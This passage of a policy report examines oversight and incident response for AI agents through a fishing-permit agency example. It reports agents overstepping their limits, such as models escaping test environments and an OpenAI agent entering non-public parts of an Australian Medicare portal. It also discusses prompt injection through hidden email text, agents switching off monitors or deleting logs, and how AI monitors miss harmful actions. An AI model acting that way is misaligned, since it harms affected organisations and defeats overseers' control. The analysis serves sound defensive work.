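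NSA recommends choosing servers whose developers still maintain them, since many popular ones have been abandoned. It advises organisations to review the code strictly, run servers locally when they handle private data, and send outgoing traffic through a filter. Each tool should run in a sandbox, and the log should record its exact inputs and the identities involved. The fishing agency could add a simple check of its own by storing a copy of every approved tool description and disconnecting any server whose description changes. This check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would miss a server that changed its code and kept its description. Running servers locally helps with that, because the agency then decides when to install new code.

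#### Open-weight models and upkeep

An agency can run the model in-house as well by using an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Permit holders' emails then never have to leave the agency's network. The model also stays the same until the agency replaces it, so test results remain valid longer than they would with a cloud service.

An agency that runs an open-weight model in-house loses the filters that a cloud provider runs around its model and has to supply its own. Attackers can download the same weights and practise in private, with unlimited attempts and no provider to notice. The agency also has to confirm that its copy matches the developer's original. A match shows only that nobody altered the file in transit, since any harmful behaviour trained into the original would remain. An in-house agent with an open-weight model therefore depends even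 more on enforcement outside the model.

Upkeep is the main argument against running agents in-house. Suppose an agency's agents use 12 tool servers, each server gets one update a month, and a proper review of each update takes half a day. The reviews would take 72 working days a year, about a third of one employee's time, not counting the work of patching the operating system and retesting the model. A large department can spare the staff for this. A small agency that cannot say who would do the work should probably buy a hosted agent, even though it would lose some control.

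### One task across all three settings

Suppose the fishing agency has an agent in each setting. An officer asks the agent on their laptop to deal with new email. It finds a request to transfer a permit to another boat and passes it to the agency's in-house agent, which updates the register. The change triggers the agent in the agency's cloud case-management software, which emails the new permit to the address in the request. A week later, the permit's real owner complains that they never asked for a transfer.

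The investigators first find that the agent is missing from the agency's inventory, because the officer installed it on the laptop without telling anyone. Current guidance makes the agency responsible for this problem. Under the joint guidance, organisations should know what their agents can reach, and NSA wants them to keep an inventory and scan their networks for unauthorised tool servers. But a network scan finds programs that accept connections, and this agent might make only outgoing ones through the officer's browser. The agency would then need monitoring software on the laptop to find it.

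The laptop agent used the officer's session, so the in-house log names the officer, who remembers asking only for help with the email. Under NSA's advice to record the identities involved, whoever runs the in-house tools should log the agent too, but they can't do so when its requests look like the officer's. They could fix this by refusing ordinary staff logins and accepting only credentials that also name an agent.

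The second break is between the agency and its cloud supplier. FedRAMP's logging indicators require the supplier to keep central logs but do not require those logs to include the agency's identifier for the original request. Investigators would have to match the agency's log entries to the supplier's by time, which becomes guesswork if the software sends dozens of permits a minute. No current guidance clearly assigns this job to either side, so the agency has to assign it in the contract.

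Responsibility is the hardest gap to close because everyone involved can defend what they did. The supplier's agent sent a permit that the register listed as valid. The in-house agent acted on a request from a signed-in officer. The officer used a tool that the agency had not blocked. FISMA and FedRAMP assign duties for each system, and the joint guidance asks operators to decide who is accountable for each agent. None of them makes anyone answerable for the whole path from the email to the new permit.

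The best candidate is the official in charge of the permit register, who is already responsible for its accuracy and can decide which agents may request a change. That official could set the register to reject any transfer that arrives without a traceable request from a registered agent. The laptop agent was not registered, so this transfer would have failed before the cloud software sent anything.

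## Whether people can notice and stop a harmful action in time

The fishing agency's register can reject a transfer that lacks a traceable request, but a registered agent can still make a harmful change while working on a genuine request. Somebody then has to notice the change, stop the agent and repair the damage. People can approve each action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, or review its actions afterwards.

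| | What it can prevent | What staff have to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The first harmful action | Decide on every request | They approve without reading |
| Live monitoring | Further harmful actions | Respond to alerts at any hour | The agent finishes before they respond |
| Review afterwards | A repeat of the same problem | Read a sample of the logs | The harm is permanent, or the log does not show its cause |

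Approval suits payments and other steps that nobody can reverse. Monitoring is better at catching actions that look harmless individually, such as reading a confidential price list and then emailing a supplier. Later review takes few resources and can reveal slow trends, such as an agent wrongly refusing a few more applications each month.

### How much people can approve

Suppose the permit agent handles 200 requests a day and takes two or three actions on each, or about 500 in all. If an officer spends 30 seconds approving each action, the approvals for this one agent take just over four hours, more than half a working day. Thirty seconds is also too short for the officer to open the original email and compare it with the register.

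An officer who has the time will still miss things. The best evidence for this comes from older research on other kinds of checking. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors in hospitals overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, but people who dismiss most alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

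Neither result involves people approving an agent's actions, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the conditions are similar. A good agent's requests are rarely harmful, so the officer approves hundreds of sound requests in a row and comes to expect the next one to be sound too.

The agency would do better to ask for fewer approvals. If the register can reverse 480 of the 500 daily actions, the officer needs to approve only the other 20. At five minutes each, these take 100 minutes, which is less than half the time and allows a proper check. Ordinary software should show the old record, the new values and the customer's email on the approval screen, rather than a summary written by the agent, because a model that has misunderstood the email will probably repeat the mistake in its summary.

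The agency can also measure whether its officers are paying attention. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the images baggage screeners see and count how many they catch. The agency could similarly mix a few false transfers into the approval queue.

### AI systems as monitors

Live monitoring doesn't require a decision on each action, but a person or another system has to read what the agent does. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers of the most advanced models rely almost entirely on AI to monitor them during testing. Painter said this is because there is too much data for people to review.

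AI monitors reduce the work people must do but do not eliminate it. Suppose an organisation runs 100 agents like the permit agent, taking 50,000 actions a day in total, of which five are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise four or five true alarms and about 500 false ones a day. Staff would have as many alerts to review as the officer had approvals, and only about one in 110 would be real. This is close to the 1% target rate at which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of targets.

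Agents can also act faster than people respond. If nobody looks at an alert for ten minutes, an agent that takes an action every five seconds will complete 120 more. The monitor should therefore pause the task at once and let a person decide whether to resume it. This makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one interrupts legitimate work, but without the pause a person would decide too late.

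Adding a second AI monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one monitor misses ten of every 100 harmful actions, a second with the same miss rate and independent errors would leave only one undetected. If the second misses half of what the first missed, five go undetected. There is good reason to expect such overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This evidence is indirect because the models were answering test questions rather than monitoring agents, but it suggests that buying the second monitor from a different supplier would only partly solve the problem.

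A monitor that reads the same email as the agent can be misled by the same hidden text. Fixed rules don't have this weakness, and neither do people who check the email against the register. Experts told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best. The argument about overlapping errors supports this view, as long as people also check some actions that the AI monitor did not flag.

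### What a log needs to show

Investigators who review a harmful action afterwards depend on the log. Ordinary entries often identify only an account, but an overlay could require, under AU-3, that they also identify the person who delegated the task and anyone who approved it. Investigators also need to be able to connect the request, the approval and the action.

Suppose an officer approves the transfer of a permit to a boat called *Marigold*, but the agent sends the register the number of a different boat, *Marigold II*. A log entry that reads "approved by officer" would be true, but it would make the officer look responsible for the agent's error. The log needs to record the exact values the officer saw and those the register received. Better still, the software can compare the two and refuse the change if they differ.

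The log should also record the agent's permissions at the time of the action and the rule that allowed it, because staff may have changed both since. It should include blocked attempts too. Software outside the agent has to write these entries, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to list each AI system's identities, keys and delegation tokens before an incident occurs. Without that list, investigators may not know which logs to collect. No official standard yet specifies what those logs should contain. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, but its workshop report leaves monitoring and evidence collection to future work.

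### The incidents of 2026

Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers said that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have occurred, which suggests that they doubt their companies' monitoring. The disclosed cases also do not show how common misbehaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

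#### The Medicare portal

The best-known case involves an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. Anyone can download health statistics from its public side without signing in. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare entered parts of the site that the government says were not public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

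Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Albanese made the incident public two weeks after that and said it had taken OpenAI "way too long" to disclose it, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

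The known harm was small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual records. But they disagreed about what the agent had done. OpenAI said it had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, while Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. The breach has since prompted plans for new rules in Australia.

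The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover what had happened and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay. Evidence can also be lost during either delay. For example, a portal operator that deleted its logs after 60 days could no longer have used them to check OpenAI's account.

### Which incident definitions cover an authorised agent

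An organisation usually starts responding when somebody decides that an event is an incident, so the definition matters. Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, a significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits is a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

A *near-miss* is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, the permit agent might try to delete its own log and fail because the software blocks it. Near-misses reveal weak controls before anyone suffers harm, and they are probably far more common than incidents.

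The agencies do not count an action caused by prompt injection as a control incident, because the agent was following instructions, even though they came from an attacker. This distinction is reasonable for statistics, since an agent that goes wrong by itself needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has tricked. It is much less useful in the first hour of an incident, when staff who see an agent emailing a customer list cannot tell whether hidden text caused it. Until they know, they should respond the same way in either case.

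NSA (2026) blurred the distinction when it announced the practices, describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent's actions are outside the user's intent, so someone who read only the announcement would count them as control incidents. They might also leave out a breach that stayed inside a test environment, which the practices include.

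Older definitions have different gaps. The FISMA definition, which SP 800-61 uses, requires either harm "without lawful authority" or a breach of a law or policy. SecurityWeek reported that CISA used another definition in its first AI incident exercise in 2024. Under that definition, an event had to endanger the AI system, another system that it enabled or created, or information stored on either, and also had to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention.

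The hardest test for all of them is an authorised agent that causes harm when no attacker is involved. Suppose an officer asks the permit agent to clear out expired permits. The agency has recently extended some of them, but the agent misses the change and uses a valid credential to cancel 300 valid permits. The table compares this event with three others.

| Event | FISMA and SP 800-61 | CISA's 2024 exercise | October 2026 practices |
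|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels valid permits by mistake | Only if it broke a law or policy | Unclear, because the agent works as usual | Yes, if the task implied a limit to expired permits |
| Hidden text makes the agent transfer a permit | Yes, because the attacker lacks authority | Probably | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| Agent under test breaks into another company's server | Yes, for that company | Probably not, because the AI did not enable or create that server | Yes, for whoever ran the test |
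| Software blocks the agent from deleting its log | Yes, if a policy protects the log | Probably not | Near-miss |

The October definition covers the cancelled permits best because it includes implicit limits. But an agency could argue that the agent merely did its job badly, and the agency has a reason to prefer that reading, even though the owners of 300 boats would be stuck in harbour either way.

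Other official documents leave the same gap. Australia's *Information security manual* (2026) frames its advice on incident policies around "malicious activity", which does not cover an honest mistake. The NIST presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) finds that the working definition NIST shares with CISA fits incidents in which AI is the victim or target, and the permit agent is neither. The idea of an AI incident without an attacker dates back to at least 2021, when a white paper cited by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, listed "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional failures.

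Under a simpler rule, any agent action that causes or nearly causes serious damage would trigger the same first steps, and investigators would record the cause later. This would produce more reports, including some of ordinary mistakes, so the agency would need a threshold, such as 50 wrong records or any release of personal data.

### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA divide their ten practices among five stages, but expect organisations to consult all of them throughout an incident.

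The two practices on preparation are the most detailed. *Design and implement technical controls* begins with least privilege, clear instructions about a task's scope, and a short list of network addresses an agent may contact. The agencies also suggest running agents on infrastructure that is discarded after each task, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next one. They single out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Organisations should write a policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, and have software enforce it.

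As part of this first practice, the agencies depart from older security advice by telling organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A forgotten test account may be a small risk if only a determined intruder would look for it, but it is a much larger one if an agent comes across it while trying to finish a job.

*Build organizational and personnel response readiness* covers severity scores, drills, criteria for recognising incidents, and a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has harmed them. It also recommends independent auditors. Johnson notes that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR, and should use established incident response firms. These firms know how to preserve evidence and deal with victims but may know less about how models behave,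 so a serious investigation probably needs both research groups and response firms.

The agencies want organisations to *monitor for unexpected activity* and to *validate and secure monitors*. A monitor that has failed, or that an agent has switched off, raises no alerts, so staff may assume that nothing is wrong. An operator could validate a monitor by having a script take forbidden actions at random times and checking how many trigger alerts. It could secure the monitor by running it under an account that no agent can access.

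Johnson writes that the agencies warn in their guidance against relying only on AI systems for monitoring. The passage he quotes covers only the testing of controls before deployment, which the agencies want both people and AI systems to carry out. The warning would also be sensible for monitoring.

The response practices are to *collect, retain, and analyze evidence* and to *mitigate and shut down undesired activity*. These can conflict, because shutting an agent down may erase its working memory. Software could automatically save a copy of that memory when it pauses the agent. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example if it has cancelled an old permit but not yet issued the new one. Saul suggests preparing a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking live services, and the consequences of doing nothing.

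Staff also need permission to act. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that in December, after intrusions by attackers who used AI agents, CISA urged organisations to authorise containment in advance. This advice also suits an organisation's own agents. If the night duty officer has to wake a director before disconnecting the permit agent, the agent keeps working in the meantime.

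The only recovery practice is to *verify and strengthen containment before resuming* the agent's activity. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. OpenAI similarly argues in its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It admits that making these documents as rigorous as aviation safety arguments is still an aspiration.

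The last three practices, to *coordinate with affected parties*, *notify government* and *share information publicly*, serve different purposes. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of AI developers, distinguishes formal notice to government from the continuing exchange of safety lessons. Victims need a third kind of information, the facts about their own systems, and they need it first.

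### What deployers can use

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that they are aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. They "may also apply" to deployers. The NSA went further and strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

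A deployer such as the fishing agency can use much of the advice on access, drills and shutdown. But it cannot protect the weights of a model it rents, and it cannot discard infrastructure that includes the national permit register after each task. Recovery also differs, because a developer can end a test and start again, while the agency has to restore 300 permits, tell the owners, work out who lost a day's fishing, and keep issuing permits by hand until the agent is safe to restart.

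Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, acknowledges that the incidents at AI providers may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test advanced models. But the executives he interviewed said that businesses can no longer assume a provider's safeguards will meet their needs. Although these executives work for companies that sell security products and services, the incidents at the providers support their claim.

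Deployers can also draw on the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), which covers the separate responsibilities of providers and their customers and aligns its advice with SP 800-61. Few organisations seem to have used such advice so far. Hengesbaugh, who heads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that not many have updated their response plans for AI incidents, though this is an informed impression rather than a survey finding. NIST plans further work on how developers, deployers and users should share these responsibilities.

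### Third parties

An agent may harm an organisation that neither built nor deployed it. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies devote one of the ten practices to affected parties and recommend a channel for their reports. Victims can also use SP 800-61, which is for every organisation's incident response team. Its guidance still applies when an agent is responsible, since closing a breached account is much the same task whether a person or an agent broke in.

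But a victim cannot obtain the agent's log without the operator's help, and a voluntary practice does not guarantee that help, so Parnes's criticism holds on this point. Services Australia waited 84 days for a notice about its own portal. Even then, the government and OpenAI disagreed about whether the agent had written files. A useful notice would list the time of every request, the addresses and accounts the agent used, and each file it read or changed, and would state whether the agent still had access. Services Australia could have compared such a list with its own records in an afternoon, if it had kept them.

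Security experts also regard information about incidents as a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. Sharing incident reports and threat information ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, while response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some contributors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the report's recommendations. This conflict matters less for incident sharing, which is one of the less commercial recommendations.

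#### Drills and data that would settle the dispute

CISA has run two discussion exercises on AI incidents. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Participants in such an exercise already know that an incident has occurred in the scenario, so it cannot test whether they would notice one.

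A live drill could test how quickly people notice a harmful action and respond to it. An AI company and an organisation that volunteers for the drill would agree that, at some point in the next three months, a script posing as an agent would enter a copy of the volunteer's system and change some files. Neither side's security staff would know the date. The organisers would measure how long each side took to detect the intrusion, how long the company took to notify the volunteer, and whether the volunteer could find every changed file from that notice alone. The volunteers should include a small clinic or council, since a large company's security team might manage without much help.

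A similar drill could compare the forms of oversight. The organisers would hide the same harmful actions in several officers' approval queues, with 20 requests a day in some queues and 500 in others, and run an AI monitor on every queue. They would count how many harmful actions each officer missed, how many the monitor missed, and how many both missed.

Real incidents could supply the rest of the evidence if operators published five dates for each one: when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, when the agent stopped, and when the victim and the government each found out. Operators should also record who noticed first. OpenAI and Anthropic could start with the cases they have disclosed. If most victims were told within a few days and could trace what the agent had done, voluntary practices would be adequate for victims. If many waited as long as Services Australia did, or discovered the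 intrusion themselves before anyone told them, victims would need a right to prompt notice and to the agent's log.

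## Whether security requirements should be voluntary or binding

The October practices on incidents are voluntary, so a victim would have a right to prompt notice only if a law or contract provided it. The five countries' joint guidance, both Singaporean documents and the Irish advice are also voluntary. Some governments, companies and campaigners think voluntary guidance is the right approach for now, while others think it relies too much on the goodwill of whoever runs the agent.

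### The case for voluntary guidance

In the United States, trade associations make most of the case for voluntary requirements. Wallsten and Oh Lam list USTelecom, BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association among those that asked NIST for voluntary, risk-based guidance that does not prescribe methods. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed with them. The associations' members would have to pay to comply with binding rules, which gives the associations a financial reason to prefer voluntary ones.

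The best argument for voluntary requirements is that the technology changes faster than legislation. A law drafted in the summer of 2024 would have missed the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released that November. A law can also make a bad idea hard to undo. If a legislature had required human approval of every agent action, the fishing agency's officer would have no time to check any of them properly.

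The European Union's experience gives this argument some support. Its AI Act sets general duties, and companies rely on technical standards to learn how to meet them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and it postpones the main duties. But a supporter of binding rules could fairly reply that the delay in standards is no argument against having duties.

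ACT, an association of app makers, raised a separate concern about small developers, warning NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant cloud company. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A $200,000 assessment would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% at one with $1 million.

### The case for binding rules

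Supporters of binding rules argue that operators have too little incentive to buy safeguards when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the operator $1 million and other people $9 million. The safeguard would save the operator an average of $10,000 a year, so buying it makes no commercial sense. But it would save the operator and others a combined average of $100,000 a year, twice what it costs. An operator that had to pay for all the harm would buy it.

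People harmed by an agent often had no part in the decision to use it. The owners of the 300 cancelled fishing permits did not choose the agency's agent, and they cannot go to another permit office. Uneven adoption of voluntary requirements also penalises careful companies, which pay for safeguards that their competitors skip.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a policy group concerned with large-scale AI risks, Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response* that clear liability is the most effective way to get organisations to adopt security practices. He wants the authorities to confirm that existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud already make developers and deployers liable, which would not necessarily require new statutes. He also proposes minimum security requirements in federal purchasing, and mandatory incident reports from organisations above a certain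 scale or capability.

Mallah's argument for mandatory reports is the strongest of these. Organisations have good reasons to keep incidents quiet, so voluntary reports will always give an incomplete picture. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, which is consistent with this argument, though one case cannot establish it. A duty to report would not reveal incidents that nobody notices.

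The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of rule. Rapid change is a good reason to keep particular filters or tests out of law. But an operator's duty to notify victims within, say, 72 hours makes sense whichever attacks are current, so rapid change is a weak argument against requiring it.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

Wallsten and Oh Lam write that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts, government buyers and insurers to adopt whatever NIST publishes on agents. This has happened with earlier security guidance.

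Procurement is the most direct way to make voluntary guidance binding. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, its guidance on protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. The Defense Department wrote it into contracts, so suppliers had to comply by the end of 2017 or give up the work.

*System authorisation* applies within government. A mandatory federal standard issued under FISMA requires agencies to choose controls from SP 800-53. Once NIST finishes its agent overlays, the official who decides whether a system may operate could make an overlay a condition of approval. The agency would then have to pass the relevant requirements on to its suppliers, as it already does with FedRAMP requirements.

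Negligence cases apply pressure after harm has occurred. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. A published list of safeguards for agents would help the claimant show what reasonable care looks like, but it would also help careful defendants. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain claims over data breaches.

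Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them. A company also cannot easily blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay under C$1,000 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have more trouble proving the cause, because the defendant usually holds the agent's log.

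*Insurance* could work earlier, since an insurer can ask about safeguards before it sells a policy and charge more if they are missing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The lawsuits grew from a low base and are not specific to agents. The gaps in cover matter more, because an insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to ask how a customer controls its agents.

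#### Whether a standard can entrench one firm's design

If guidance gains force in these ways, a company whose product matches it gains an advantage even though nobody passed a law. Wallsten and Oh Lam regard agent identity as the clearest example. Several companies that commented to NIST promoted their own approach as the foundation for agent identity. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on them. If NIST adopted such a design, every competitor would have to build around it.

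Smaller firms also have designs to promote. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes an identity system from Kroehl's company, MolTrust, that lets anyone check an agent's signed credentials without a central service. The formats are open, but MolTrust is currently the only company running the main registry. If a government wrote this system into its guidance, MolTrust would be hard to avoid, at least until others ran their own registries.

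Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think large companies have captured the process so far, because the comments came from firms that sell many different parts of an agent system and no single part is concentrated in a few firms. They also think making a framework voluntary does little to prevent entrenchment. This second claim seems slightly too strong, because a company that departs from a statute has broken the law, while one that departs from a voluntary standard can try to persuade a court or a customer that its own method is as good.

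Specifying results is a better way to avoid favouring a particular design. A government could require every request to identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and require systems to reject any grant of permission that has become broader along the delegation chain. Suppliers could meet both requirements with OAuth, MolTrust's credentials or something new, and a public set of tests could check them all. Agents from different companies would still need some shared format to work together, so the risk of favouring a particular design remains.

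### What binds agent deployers in December 2026

No general US federal statute sets security requirements for a private company's AI agents, though laws for particular sectors, such as health care, still apply when the company uses an agent. Federal agencies have firmer duties because FISMA covers their systems and those that contractors run for them, whether or not an agent is involved.

The White House budget office added duties for AI in April 2025, when its memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agent that cancels the permits people need to earn a living could well count as high-impact. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. A companion memorandum on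 buying AI, M-25-22, covers matters such as dependence on one supplier and the use of agency data for training.

#### The European Union

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

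The duties most relevant to security apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Kroehl places the Article 14 duty on whoever relies on the agent, which is only partly right because the provider must build in the means of oversight. Article 15 requires resistance to attempts by outsiders to alter a system's behaviour, which should include prompt injection.

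None of these three articles applies yet. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that deals with the public already has to meet Article 50, which requires transparency but does not make the agent more secure. Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that people must be told they are dealing with AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. An agent that talks only to other machines does not have to give this notice.

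The Act's approach to risk fits agents badly because it depends mainly on a system's intended purpose. The July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency. Many agents fit that description, including some whose access would let them do great damage. The European Commission's draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk may help with borderline cases. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, so guidance can gain force in Europe too.

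Two general cybersecurity laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and hardware sold in the EU, including makers of agents that people install on their laptops. NIS2, a directive that member states apply through their own laws, covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, along with central government.

NIS2 has one clear advantage over FISMA. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone acted without authority. If an authorised agent wrongly cancelled 300 permits, that would therefore count as an incident, and the agent's operator would have to report it if the disruption was serious enough. The European Commission's proposed changes to NIS2 were still going through the legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

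| Rule | Who has to comply | Main duties that affect agents | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | US federal agencies and contractors running their systems | Choose and test security controls, approve each system | In force |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Test, monitor, provide human oversight | Deadline was April 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI that deals with people | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
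| AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Allow oversight, resist attacks, keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Report exploited flaws, build securely | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Manage security risks, report serious incidents | In force through national laws |

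#### Australia and China

Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. The government now plans new rules because of the Medicare breach, where the existing ones would have been of little use. Australia's data breach scheme requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the people affected by a serious breach, but OpenAI was the intruder, and the government believed that no personal information had been accessed. To cover such a case, a new duty to notify would have to apply to whoever runs the agent and include any unauthorised entry into a system.

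China's 2023 rules on generative AI bind companies that offer such services to the public. They exempt organisations that use the technology only internally, so they do not cover an agent that updates a company's own records. The reported restriction on OpenClaw in state offices targets an agent specifically, but it covers one product and sets no requirements that other agents could meet. The advice from China's computer emergency team on running OpenClaw safely is voluntary.

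### The gap in US bank guidance

An organisation can be responsible for an agent without knowing which controls regulators consider adequate, as banks can. On 17 April 2026 the three main US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the danger of loss from relying on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits.

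A bank might use an agent to open accounts for small businesses. If the bank rated each company's risk with an ordinary statistical model, the guidance would apply. It covers validating the model before first use, having independent experts challenge it, and comparing its ratings with later outcomes. The guidance no longer applies once an agent both produces the rating and opens the account, so the bank gets less help with the system that can do more damage.

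Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office had found that the older guidance was in effect a rule, which may explain why the agencies were so explicit this time that the guidance is not enforceable. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. If a bank's agent opens accounts for money launderers, supervisors can judge the bank's controls inadequate, even though the bank had no agreed standard to meet beforehand.

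The gap also makes gradual changes easier to miss. Joshi and colleagues describe how financial firms start with an agent that only supports decisions, then relax its approval requirements a little at a time. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system but still has only the controls of a cautious pilot, without anyone having decided that it should. If a review were required whenever an agent gained a new power, somebody would have to decide whether the agent should have it.

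In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical but insists that banks must still deal with the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can use their existing tools. State attorneys general want more, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, which reports that they want Congress to do the opposite of the agencies that left agentic AI out.

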